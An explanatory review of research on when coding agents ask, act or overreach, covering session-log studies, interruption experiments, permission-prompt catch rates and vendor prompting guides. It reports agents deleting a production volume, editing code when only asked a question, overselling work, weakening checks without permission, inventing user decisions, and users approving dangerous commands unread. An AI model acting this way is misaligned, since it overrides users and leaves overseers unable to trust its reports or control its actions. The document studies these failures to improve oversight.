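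An agent's explanation can still suggest where to look for the cause. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, which is plausible because its task was in staging. If that is true, the agent needed better information about Railway. If it never considered which environment the volume belonged to, better information might not have helped, and it needed a habit of checking before it deleted anything. The confession supports both readings, because the agent admits both to guessing and to not understanding what it was doing.

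The log is better evidence for what happened, since it records which files the agent opened, where it found the token and what command it sent. To find out why, an investigator can run the same task many times and change one thing at a time, such as the name of the volume or the wording of a rule. Qu and colleagues did this by comparing what agents did with and without a statement of what the user had authorised, so they didn't need the agents to explain themselves.

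## What logs of real coding sessions show

Logs of real sessions record what programmers typed, what the agent replied and which commands it ran. They can show how often agents ask, guess and overstep in ordinary work, which benchmarks and accident reports can't. Three large studies of such logs came out in 2026:

| Study | Sessions | Period | Whose sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 500,000 in its main comparison | Late 2025 to early 2026 | People using Claude Code interactively |
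| *SWE-chat* | Almost 18,000 | January to September 2026 | 589 developers with public projects, mostly using Claude Code |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 | September 2024 to April 2026 | Developers who published their chats with Cursor, Claude Code and other tools |

Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions from the first release of *SWE-chat*, so those two studies are not independent. In all three studies, language models assigned many of the labels because there were too many sessions for people to read.

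### Claude Code's questions and its users' interruptions

Anthropic had Claude judge how complex the user's goal was in each session. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic takes Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. That may be right, but complex tasks also involve more decisions. If a turn on the hardest tasks involves ten times as many decisions as a turn on the easiest, and Claude asks twice as often, it asks about each decision only a fifth as often.

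Claude also worked out why it had stopped or why the user had interrupted. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it a technical detail it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other details for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was too slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
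| To clear up a request that was vague or incomplete | 13% | They could carry on alone with the help they had | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 per cent of the stops were clearly about what the user had asked for. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, which is often a question about how to do something. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

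The reasons for interruptions are less reliable, because Claude inferred them from transcripts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 65 per cent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they requested. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because they count developers rather than interruptions. But they suggest that many of the corrections in Anthropic's largest group were for misread requests and unrequested changes.

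Users gave Claude more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve every step seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

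Part of the change may come from who keeps using the product, since people who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have left long before reaching 750 sessions. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default in those months. It now starts in auto mode, so the approval figures no longer apply to new users.

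### Questions in 3 per cent of turns

The sessions in *SWE-chat*, a dataset built by Stanford researchers, come from developers who installed a tool made by the company Entire.io. The tool saves each session and links it to the code the developer commits (records in the project's history), so the researchers could track what happened to the agent's code as well as what people said about it.

Many of the developers' messages didn't call for an edit. The most common specific request, at 18.2 per cent of prompts, was for help in understanding existing code or behaviour, such as "Why does the login test fail?" Git operations made up 12.6 per cent, and requests for new code 12.1 per cent.

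Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the committed code the agent had written. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns. More often, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken, which they did in about 46 per cent of prompts. Including interruptions, the total was 50.2 per cent. The rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

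Agents asked in 6.8 per cent of turns when the job was to write code, and in 2.7 per cent when it was to explain or test code. This makes sense if explaining involves fewer choices that a user would care about. But the low rate would be a problem if agents edit code without asking when the user requested an explanation.

The researchers conclude that people often redirect the agent after seeing its plan but before it changes any code. The command Claude Code uses to leave plan mode made up only 0.1 per cent of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7 per cent of interruptions.

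### Why the two studies disagree about questions

*SWE-chat* found that Claude asked questions much less often than in Anthropic's study, which surprised the researchers. The two studies differ much less on user behavior. Developers in *SWE-chat* interrupted about as often as the newest users in Anthropic's data.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as a question. *SWE-chat* appears to count only calls to Claude Code's tool for asking multiple-choice questions. Its example of a clarification is one of these calls, and the dataset contains 8,601 of them for about 229,000 prompts. That is 3.8 per cent, which is close to the reported rate. Anthropic had Claude read the session and judge why the agent had stopped, a method that can also pick up questions in ordinary text.

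Claude might explain why the login test fails and then ask, "Would you like me to update the test?" That is a good response to most users who ask why the test fails, but a count of tool calls would miss it because Claude ends the turn without calling the tool. The figure of 3 per cent may therefore leave out some of the best questions that agents ask.

Anthropic's list of reasons is also broad, since it includes requests for passwords and test results. If Claude stopped to ask for something in 8 per cent of turns, and its reasons followed the proportions in the table, it would stop to offer a choice or clarify a vague request in only 3.8 per cent of turns. In that case, a difference in definitions could explain nearly all of the gap.

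The mix of tasks probably matters too. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in *SWE-chat* and about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, which suggests the *SWE-chat* developers gave the agent smaller jobs. In both studies, the rate of questions was at least twice as high for some kinds of work as for others. But the rate in *SWE-chat* was only 6.8 per cent for prompts that asked for code, so a different mix of tasks could not raise the overall rate much above that.

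The samples also cover different people. Anthropic's includes private and company projects, while *SWE-chat* covers early adopters who work in the open, and about 16 per cent of its sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Some *SWE-chat* prompts may not come from people at all. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined the opening requests from more than 6,000 *SWE-chat* sessions and kept 718 after removing conversation, text generated by other tools and pasted model output. *SWE-chat* filters out apparent bots, but if some turns that began with automatic text remain, they would lower the rate of questions, because nobody may have been there to answer.

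Timing is the weakest explanation for the difference, because the two studies overlap in early 2026 and the rate in *SWE-chat* hardly changed afterwards. The 3 per cent figure is probably a minimum for how often Claude Code asks questions. The transcripts are public, so researchers could test this by counting the questions in the agent's closing messages.

### Misread requests and overreach

Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns, meaning points where the agent departed from what the developer had said or meant and the developer visibly objected. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible breakdowns with quotations. A second pass cut the 29,896 candidates to 16,118. Two people then checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

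| What the agent did | Share of breakdowns |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer requested | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one breakdown can take more than one form. Thirty-nine per cent of overreach cases also involved a misread request. About a third of all breakdowns involved a misreading, overreach or both.

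In 44 per cent of the cases where the agent misread the developer's intent, the request had left out something important. In one case, the agent took "paginate" to mean infinite scroll. When agents overreached, they usually either treated a question or a request for an explanation as permission to edit, as with the developer who asked about slide 2, or did more than a narrow task required. Tang and colleagues don't count these two kinds of overreach separately, so their results don't show how often agents respond to a question with an edit.

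In the study, "premature action", at 11.11 per cent, means only acting before gathering enough information about the project. It caused 41 per cent of the cases where the agent misdiagnosed a technical problem. The combined figure for misreading and overreach is a better guide to how often agents act before the user has decided, though it also includes cases where the user had decided but hadn't said so.

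Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages in terminal tools, such as Claude Code, and about 13 per 100 in code editors, such as Cursor. Both rates are lower than the rate of pushback in *SWE-chat*, which was 46 per 100 prompts, even though most of the terminal sessions Tang and colleagues studied came from *SWE-chat*.

The studies counted different things. A developer who complains four times about the same fault may count as four prompts with pushback in *SWE-chat* but only one breakdown in the study by Tang and colleagues. *SWE-chat* also counts people who change their minds, with messages such as "on second thought, skip the tests". Tang and colleagues deliberately left out doubtful cases. *SWE-chat* therefore doesn't show that agents make a mistake in half of their turns.

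Developers visibly objected to an agent misreading a request or overreaching about 1.5 times per 100 messages in terminal tools and nearly 5 times per 100 in editors. These are rough estimates, calculated by combining the rates and shares.

*SWE-chat* takes the contrast between rare questions and frequent pushback as a sign that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because asking about the user's wishes would not have prevented ordinary bugs. If misreadings and overreach occur in about 1.5 per cent of terminal turns and Claude Code already asks in at least 3 per cent, an agent that asked at the right moments might not have to ask much more often than it does now. This comparison leaves out unwanted actions that drew no objection and breakdowns that the agent's questions had already prevented. Still, it suggests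 that agents have more to gain from choosing their questions better than from asking many more.

### What an ordinary mistake costs

Tang and colleagues found that 90.50 per cent of breakdowns wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did no other damage. A further 8.44 per cent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 breakdowns (0.07 per cent), or about one in every 1,900 sessions, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work, and in another, an agent published a release without confirmation.

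These proportions are less exact than they appear, because severity was the hardest thing to label. GPT-5.4's severity labels matched those of human experts in only 64 per cent of a sample. The researchers repeated the analysis using Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 sessions, and its labels separated wasted effort from reversible damage differently. For this second analysis, the researchers report only that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2 per cent. Lasting damage is therefore rare in these logs, but its true share could be many times 0.07 per cent.

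Damage may also be rare because developers catch mistakes early. In cases where the log showed how a breakdown was resolved, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected 91 per cent of the time, and corrected itself 3 per cent of the time. When an agent works overnight, no developer is there to object. Mistakes also spread further in terminal tools, where people tend to hand over larger jobs. Of the mistakes that did damage there, 31 per cent affected parts of the project outside the immediate task and 8 per cent affected outside systems, compared with 13 and 2 per cent in editors.

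Developers took over the work themselves in 13 per cent of the resolved cases where the agent had overreached, compared with 6 per cent overall. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking undo is easier than telling the agent exactly what to put back.

*SWE-chat* reports that 59.4 per cent of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits, and that the developers deleted about 30 per cent. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had moved elsewhere, and in 92 nothing similar reappeared. Unrequested edits account for an unknown share of the wasted code, because people also throw away code they asked for when it doesn't work or when they only wanted to try something out.

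### Changes from 2025 to 2026

Breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, falling by nearly 10 per 100 user messages over a year in the trend that Tang and colleagues fitted. One likely reason is that agents improved. Another is that more of the later sessions came from terminal tools, which have fewer breakdowns per message. A complete move from editors to terminals would by itself lower the rate by about 8 per 100, so the shift could explain a good part of the fall.

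Overreach, faulty code and wrong diagnoses also made up a smaller share of breakdowns over time, while violated instructions and false reports made up a larger share. These changes went in the same direction in editors and terminals, although some were not statistically significant in terminal sessions alone. The share of misread requests showed no significant trend in either.

Since the total was falling, the rising share means that this fault improved more slowly than the others, not that agents broke instructions more often. Agents seem to have become better at writing code and keeping to the job, but made less progress in following rules the user had already stated. Tang and colleagues suspect that training rewards explain this, because it is easier to test whether code works than whether the agent respected a constraint.

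*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a more recent study of such cases by the research lab Transluce, looked for two behaviours in 8,600 sessions from *SWE-chat* and Transluce's own work. One was overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The other was weakening a check on its work without the user's permission. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and another model then argued against every case marked as severe (blatant or with serious consequences).

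Severe overselling occurred in 1.8 per cent of the *SWE-chat* sessions and severe weakening of checks in 1.9 per cent. One user accounted for almost half of the cases of weakened checks, perhaps because their projects had unusually explicit rules for review, so the rate for a typical developer could be quite different. Transluce often attributed these cases to overeagerness. In one, the user had already decided how the work should be done and had invoked a particular process for it. The agent noted that it ought to follow the process, then decided that the fix was too small to need it and went straight to writing code.

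A count of questions can mislead. By that measure, another severe case would be one of the most careful sessions in the dataset. The user had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to interview them and save their answers for other agents to rely on. The agent called the question tool sixteen times, but the tool was broken and returned only empty answers. The agent treated each empty answer as though the user had picked a specific option, and it saved a list of decisions that nobody had made. The user wrote back that they were confused about why it had not asked them anything.

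### Sessions and objections that the logs miss

The public logs come from developers who volunteered their conversations with an agent. These developers are likely to be enthusiasts, and their projects may be easier for an agent to understand than a company's old, poorly documented code. Anthropic's data don't have this problem, but they cover only Anthropic's products, and outsiders can't check the labels because the transcripts are private.

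*SWE-chat* is also missing some of the worst sessions. Its tool publishes a log only when the developer commits code, so a session may leave no record if the developer threw away everything the agent did. This would make agents look more successful than they are.

Labelling errors are a smaller concern for the main results. *SWE-chat* used a model to identify pushback, and its labels matched people's labels 79 per cent of the time on whether a message was pushback at all. That is accurate enough to show that pushback is common, but not to draw conclusions from small differences between groups.

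A more serious difficulty is that a chat log can't show whether a developer who said nothing was annoyed or pleased. Tang and colleagues required a visible objection, so their second pass rejected candidates where the agent had done something unrequested and the developer didn't comment on it. Their figures imply about 2,060 such rejections, compared with about 1,640 confirmed cases of overreach. Overreach was more than twice as common as reported if most of those developers were annoyed but quietly undid the change, and no more common than reported if most were pleased, as a programmer might be who had wanted the login test fixed all along.

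Logs are even less informative about users who have not decided what they want. *SWE-chat* labels a user a "mind changer" if they change the overall goal during a session. The label applied in 4.6 per cent of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0 per cent of the others. In Anthropic's data, changed requirements account for only 5 per cent of interruptions. But these figures count only cases where a user had one goal and then announced another. A programmer who had no view about the redirect, saw the test pass and moved on would look the same in the logs as one who had wanted that edit from the start.

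### What a question would have saved

No log records what would have happened if the agent had asked. Replaying a session with a more careful agent doesn't work directly, because the developer's recorded messages respond to what the original agent did. For example, "Undo that commit" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

Kim and colleagues built their simulated users partly to get around this. They replayed 89 recorded sessions using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In some replays, they told the agent to avoid the actions to which the real developer had objected, and in others they told it to repeat them. They scored each replay by

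score = share of goals met × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

where the messages are those that the user sent after the opening request. If the real developer had to send four further messages and the simulated one only two, the score is the share of goals met multiplied by 5/3. The agent that avoided the unwanted actions did better in 52 sessions, worse in 23 and equally well in 14.

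Avoiding these actions therefore seems to help, but far from always. With three simulators of other designs, the careful agent did not win significantly more often than it lost. The experiment probably also overstates how much asking a question would help, because the agent knew in advance exactly what to avoid. A real agent would have to notice that it was unsure, ask about the right thing and take up the user's time.

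Kim, Gwon and colleagues found in RealSWE that 88 per cent of developers' opening requests contained little beyond a statement of the problem or the feature they wanted. Only about 5 per cent included the behaviour wanted after a bug fix or the reason a feature was needed. The researchers then tested seven models on versions of the same bug reports that included different details. Stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, whereas instructions for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. So if an agent asked about the desired behaviour every time and always got a good answer, about one question in twelve would turn a failed fix into a successful one.

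How much time an agent loses by asking questions depends on how quickly the user replies. Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 in *Agentic Coding in the Wild* and found that users typically left the agent idle for minutes between turns. If each reply took five minutes, an agent that asked about every bug would spend about an hour waiting for each failed fix that its questions prevented. That could be worthwhile if the developer would lose an afternoon to a failed fix, but not if they would notice and correct it in ten minutes. An agent would need fewer questions to prevent each failure if it asked only when the code and the request left the desired behaviour unclear.

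## Studies of how people respond to questions, interruptions and approval prompts

To answer an agent's question, a user has to stop what they are doing, work out what the agent means and then find their place again, even if the reply itself takes only a few seconds. An unrequested edit takes up their attention in much the same way. Researchers have measured some of this disruption by watching people work with assistants that act or speak up unprompted.

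### Help that nobody requested

For *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues built an assistant called Codellaborator and tested three versions of it. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, using a different version each time. The first version only answered requests. The second also sent messages and edited code without being asked, for example when the student ran the program. The third did the same but showed its activity with its own cursor in the editor and notes such as "Writing code...".

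| | Only answers requests | Acts unprompted | Acts unprompted and visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disruptive (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Student knew what the assistant was doing (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Responses that students read | 175 | 364 | 314 |
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Total reading time per task | 5.6 min | 6.7 min | 5.4 min |

Students took in each response faster when the assistant was proactive, which Pu and colleagues count as a gain in efficiency. But the students had about twice as many responses to read, so they spent about as long reading in total (the last row, calculated from the two above it). They didn't finish the tasks any faster.

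Students found both proactive versions much more disruptive than the one that waited. The proactive version with a visible cursor seemed less disruptive than the other, but the difference could be due to chance. Eight students said the cursor helped them follow the assistant, and four found it distracting.

Half of the students ended up reviewing the assistant's code instead of writing their own. Some still felt in charge, but six worried about relying on the assistant too much and losing control. One described "fighting against the AI" because it kept changing code the student was still planning. Others worried that they didn't understand the finished program well enough to maintain it.

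The assistant's questions did not always give students control either. It asked one student which of them should write an import statement, and the student volunteered. The assistant replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the statement itself.

### Good and bad moments to interrupt

The students engaged with 53 per cent of the assistant's 398 unprompted interventions, ignored 35 per cent and found 12 per cent disruptive. They engaged most often just after pasting in several lines of code (73 per cent) and also responded well after running the program (67 per cent). Offers of help after 30 seconds of inactivity worked badly, because a student who had stopped typing was often thinking hard.

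In the study by Pu and colleagues, debugging accounted for 26 per cent of the interactions but only 7 per cent of the disruptions. A programmer looking at a failing test is probably fairly open to a suggestion about it. Pu and colleagues stress that the largest share of disruptions, 33 per cent, came while students were implementing the program, but that stage also accounted for 38 per cent of all interactions, so its disruption rate was no worse than average.

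Inactivity worked better as a signal in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles in which both time and help cost money. One group had no help, another could press a button for it, and a third received it automatically after a pause whose length they had set.

The button and timer groups performed about equally well. People with the timer rated the help as more useful (5.0 out of 7 versus 4.1), but this difference could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got, and the type of help could have affected both.

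The pause before someone pressed the button was typically longer than about 92 per cent of that person's other pauses, so a long pause often meant they wanted help. The timer may have annoyed people less than Codellaborator's did because they had chosen the delay. The helper also always knew the shortest solution to the puzzle, whereas a coding agent can be wrong about what the programmer wants.

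Timing also mattered in real work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as they used an assistant that suggested improvements to their code. The developers engaged with 52 per cent of the suggestions that arrived just after they had committed code. They dismissed 62 per cent of those that arrived after they had declined one of the AI's edits, though this may partly be because they had just turned down its help. An agent with a suggestion for tidying the sign-in code would do better to make it after the programmer has committed the fix to the login test.

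### Returning to interrupted work

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2009), Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, each begun after a break of at least 15 minutes. In the sessions that included any editing, programmers made their first edit within a minute only 10 per cent of the time and took more than half an hour about 30 per cent of the time.

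These figures don't measure how much a brief prompt disrupts a programmer, because the breaks were long, their causes are unknown, and some of the programmers probably spent the time debugging, which they would have had to do anyway. They are more relevant to a question that arrives after the programmer has moved on to other work. Someone who starts an agent on the login test and turns to another program has to leave that program when the agent asks about the redirect, remember what the redirect was for, and later work out where they left off.

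Parnin and Rugaber also cite experiments in which people resumed a task faster when cues to their earlier work were still on the screen. An agent could therefore make a late question less disruptive by showing the failing test, the relevant lines of code and the possible fixes with it.

### From an assistant to an agent

An agent also changes how programmers spend their time between questions. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the agent OpenHands with GitHub Copilot, which in spring 2025 mostly suggested code for the programmer to apply and run. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot but had never used a coding agent worked with each tool for 40 minutes.

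The students completed 25 per cent of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60 per cent with the agent. A correct solution took an average of 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, or 27.9 including the agent's own working time. The times are rough, because a 25 per cent success rate means only about five students reached a correct solution with Copilot.

Even so, 55 per cent said they understood Copilot's output better, and on balance the students preferred to keep using Copilot. Some complained that the agent did more than necessary or didn't know when to stop. After the agent created ten files of more than 1,000 lines each, one student asked whether the code could be simpler. Another had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. The measured time includes inspecting the agent's work and writing messages like these, so the agent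 still saved time overall, at least for the students who succeeded.

### Approving commands and plans

A permission prompt is worth the interruption only if the user actually makes a decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

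A high approval rate doesn't prove this on its own, because if 97 per cent of the commands an agent proposes are safe and useful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 per cent of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Many users evidently didn't think the decision was worth the interruption.

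In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Forty-eight per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is accurate, approving routine commands by reflex may do little harm, because people would still notice a dangerous one.

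### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command at a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automated check that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

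The testers approved 800 commands that the check blocked, and blocked only six that it allowed. Using both on every command would have raised the share caught from the check's 89.0 per cent to 89.6 per cent.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline suggests that people stop reading prompts as they become used to them, though it could also be partly because careful testers may have worked more slowly and seldom reached 50 prompts. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on.

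Some users may not have understood what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files, and 31 of those reports involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, running a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it permits whatever the script contains.

The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment. A developer protecting their own database might be far more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more alert than usual. Anthropic built the check that did so well, and it published the result to defend a change to its product. Still, developers would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as these testers to match the check, and a difference in motivation alone may not produce so large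 an improvement.

### Prompts that describe consequences

People did better in an experiment where the prompts explained in plain language what would happen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action refused 60 per cent of these.

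Participants also distinguished between actions. Only 21 per cent approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 88 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some of those approvals were probably real decisions to accept useful, unrequested help. Clear descriptions may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's testers, but these sessions were also shorter and began with questions about what people would want such an assistant to do.

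Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. In a second group, a model approved eight actions and people judged the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that judged every action.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel safer, though Yan recruited part of this group separately, so it may have differed in other ways. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor measure of how well a prompt protects people.

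### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. In 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions, the agent did serious harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure was 2.4 per cent in auto mode.

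These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

Both percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose that six in every 10,000 sessions in each mode involved serious harm, and that the systems flagged all six. If they flagged 95 sessions in total per 10,000 with manual approval and 250 per 10,000 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions involving serious harm would be 6.3 per cent with manual approval and 2.4 per cent in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. The experiment with the testers is stronger evidence, because the people and the automated check judged the same commands.

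### Whether people pay more attention to plans

The gap between rejecting 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of prompts seems to show that people engage with questions about direction and click through questions about commands. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. Suppose a plan contains 16 independent decisions and the user objects to each with a probability of only 3 per cent. The chance that they object to at least one is:

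1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

A user who paid no more attention to each decision in a plan than to each command could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. Programmers may also reject a plan as an ordinary part of developing it, for example to have a detail added. People who ask for a plan have usually already decided to review it.

Attention to larger pieces of work can fade too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for these pull requests rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent and they left 22 per cent fewer comments on the code, while their approval rate for pull requests written by people fell. Yu and colleagues think this combination fits habituation under a growing workload better than well-founded trust, though some reviewers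 may have learned that the agents deserved more trust. If an agent presented a plan for every small request, its users might start approving plans by reflex as well.

A fairer comparison would be to plant a mistake in a plan, as the vendor planted a dangerous command in a prompt, and count how many people noticed it. Even if few did, it would still make sense for the agent to ask the programmer which direction to take, because no automated check for danger can determine whether the programmer would rather restore the old redirect.

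Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. This would tell the agent more about the direction the user wants. If the agent learns only that the user refused an edit to a test, it may propose another edit to the same test.

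## The defaults that agent makers set

Before a programmer types anything, the agent's makers have influenced how much initiative it will take. They do so through training, the instructions in the harness, and each session's starting settings. They also publish principles for how their models should behave, and guides with sample instructions that developers can add.

These documents are evidence of what a company intends, but its agents may behave differently. They are most informative about actual behaviour where the company admits a fault, because it has little reason to invent one. For example, if a guide suggests an instruction to stop the model asking permission for work the user has already requested, the model presumably asks often enough to annoy people. The guides seldom give figures, though.

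### Two opposite instructions for Claude

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers all current Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and offers developers two opposite blocks of prompt text. One tells Claude to make changes by default instead of only suggesting them. If the user's intent is unclear, Claude should infer which likely action would be most useful and take it, using its tools to find missing details. The other tells Claude to leave files alone unless the user clearly asks for changes, and to respond to ambiguous requests with research and recommendations.

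If a programmer asks "Why does the login test fail?", the cautious block limits Claude to explaining the failure. Under the other block, Claude might edit the test, although it is also supposed to infer whether the programmer wants an edit at all. In Horvitz's terms, a developer who chooses between the blocks is mostly choosing a threshold for acting, because neither block gives Claude new information about what the programmer wants.

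Another block, which Anthropic suggests for Claude Opus 4.6, encourages Claude to edit files and run tests freely, but to ask before it deletes branches, overwrites shared history or posts comments that other people will see. Without this block, the model might take those actions without asking. A developer can combine it with the instruction to act by default, so that Claude takes more initiative only where the user can easily undo the result.

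### Guides for newer Claude models

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* acknowledges that the model sometimes takes too much initiative and sometimes too little. It occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or creating backup branches. Deep into a long session, it can also stop to ask permission when it already has enough information to continue. To prevent unrequested fixes in cases like the login question, Anthropic suggests telling the model to report its findings and stop when a user asks a question, describes a problem or thinks aloud.

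Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes that rule as an exception within a longer instruction for unattended work. The instruction first states that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, so the model should take any reversible step that follows from the request and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. The equivalent text for Fable 5 lacked the exception for questions.

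Anthropic says that much of the effect comes from the opening statement that the user is absent, and warns that the instruction can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. The warning matters most if a developer uses the text in a product where the programmer is at the screen, because the agent would then treat a question as far more disruptive than it is.

The same guide gives two sample instructions for handling ambiguity. Under one, the model checks with the user when different readings would lead to materially different work. Under the other, intended to prevent unrequested extras, it builds the reading that the wording and surrounding code best support and states its assumption. Asked to "add pagination", an agent following the first might ask whether the user wants numbered pages or a "Load more" button, while an agent following the second might build numbered pages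 and state that assumption. Anthropic reports that the second instruction substantially reduces unrequested additions without measurably affecting task success. That result doesn't show whether the agent chooses the right reading.

Anthropic is still adjusting this behaviour. Its list of what has changed in Fable 5.2 includes approvals, code ownership and "caution that builds up".

### OpenAI's advice from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

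In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* suggested an instruction telling the agent never to ask a person to confirm or clarify its assumptions. The agent is to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document it afterwards, on the grounds that it can always adjust later. OpenAI presented this as one example of how to control an agent's eagerness. The instruction works well enough for editing a test file under version control, but it would be bad advice for deleting login records. Even in ordinary code, the programmer would learn of the assumption only after the agent had built on it.

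The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* goes further. OpenAI tuned it on internal tests for several qualities, including "bias for action". Under it, the agent should not end its turn with a clarifying question unless it is truly blocked, and should end every run with either an edit or a specific obstacle and a question about it. Taken literally, these rules would not let the agent explain the login failure and stop, although the prompt makes an exception for code reviews. As safeguards, the agent must not discard work with destructive git commands unless the user asks, and must stop if it notices changes it did not make.

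OpenAI recommends this degree of autonomy for running tests, but adds that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". A prompt tuned on tests where nobody can answer the agent's questions may discourage the agent from asking, for the same reason that training on such tests does.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has a more selective rule. The model should ask narrow questions, and only when a missing detail could significantly change the result or when proceeding without it would be risky. This is close to a value-of-information rule, but without numbers.

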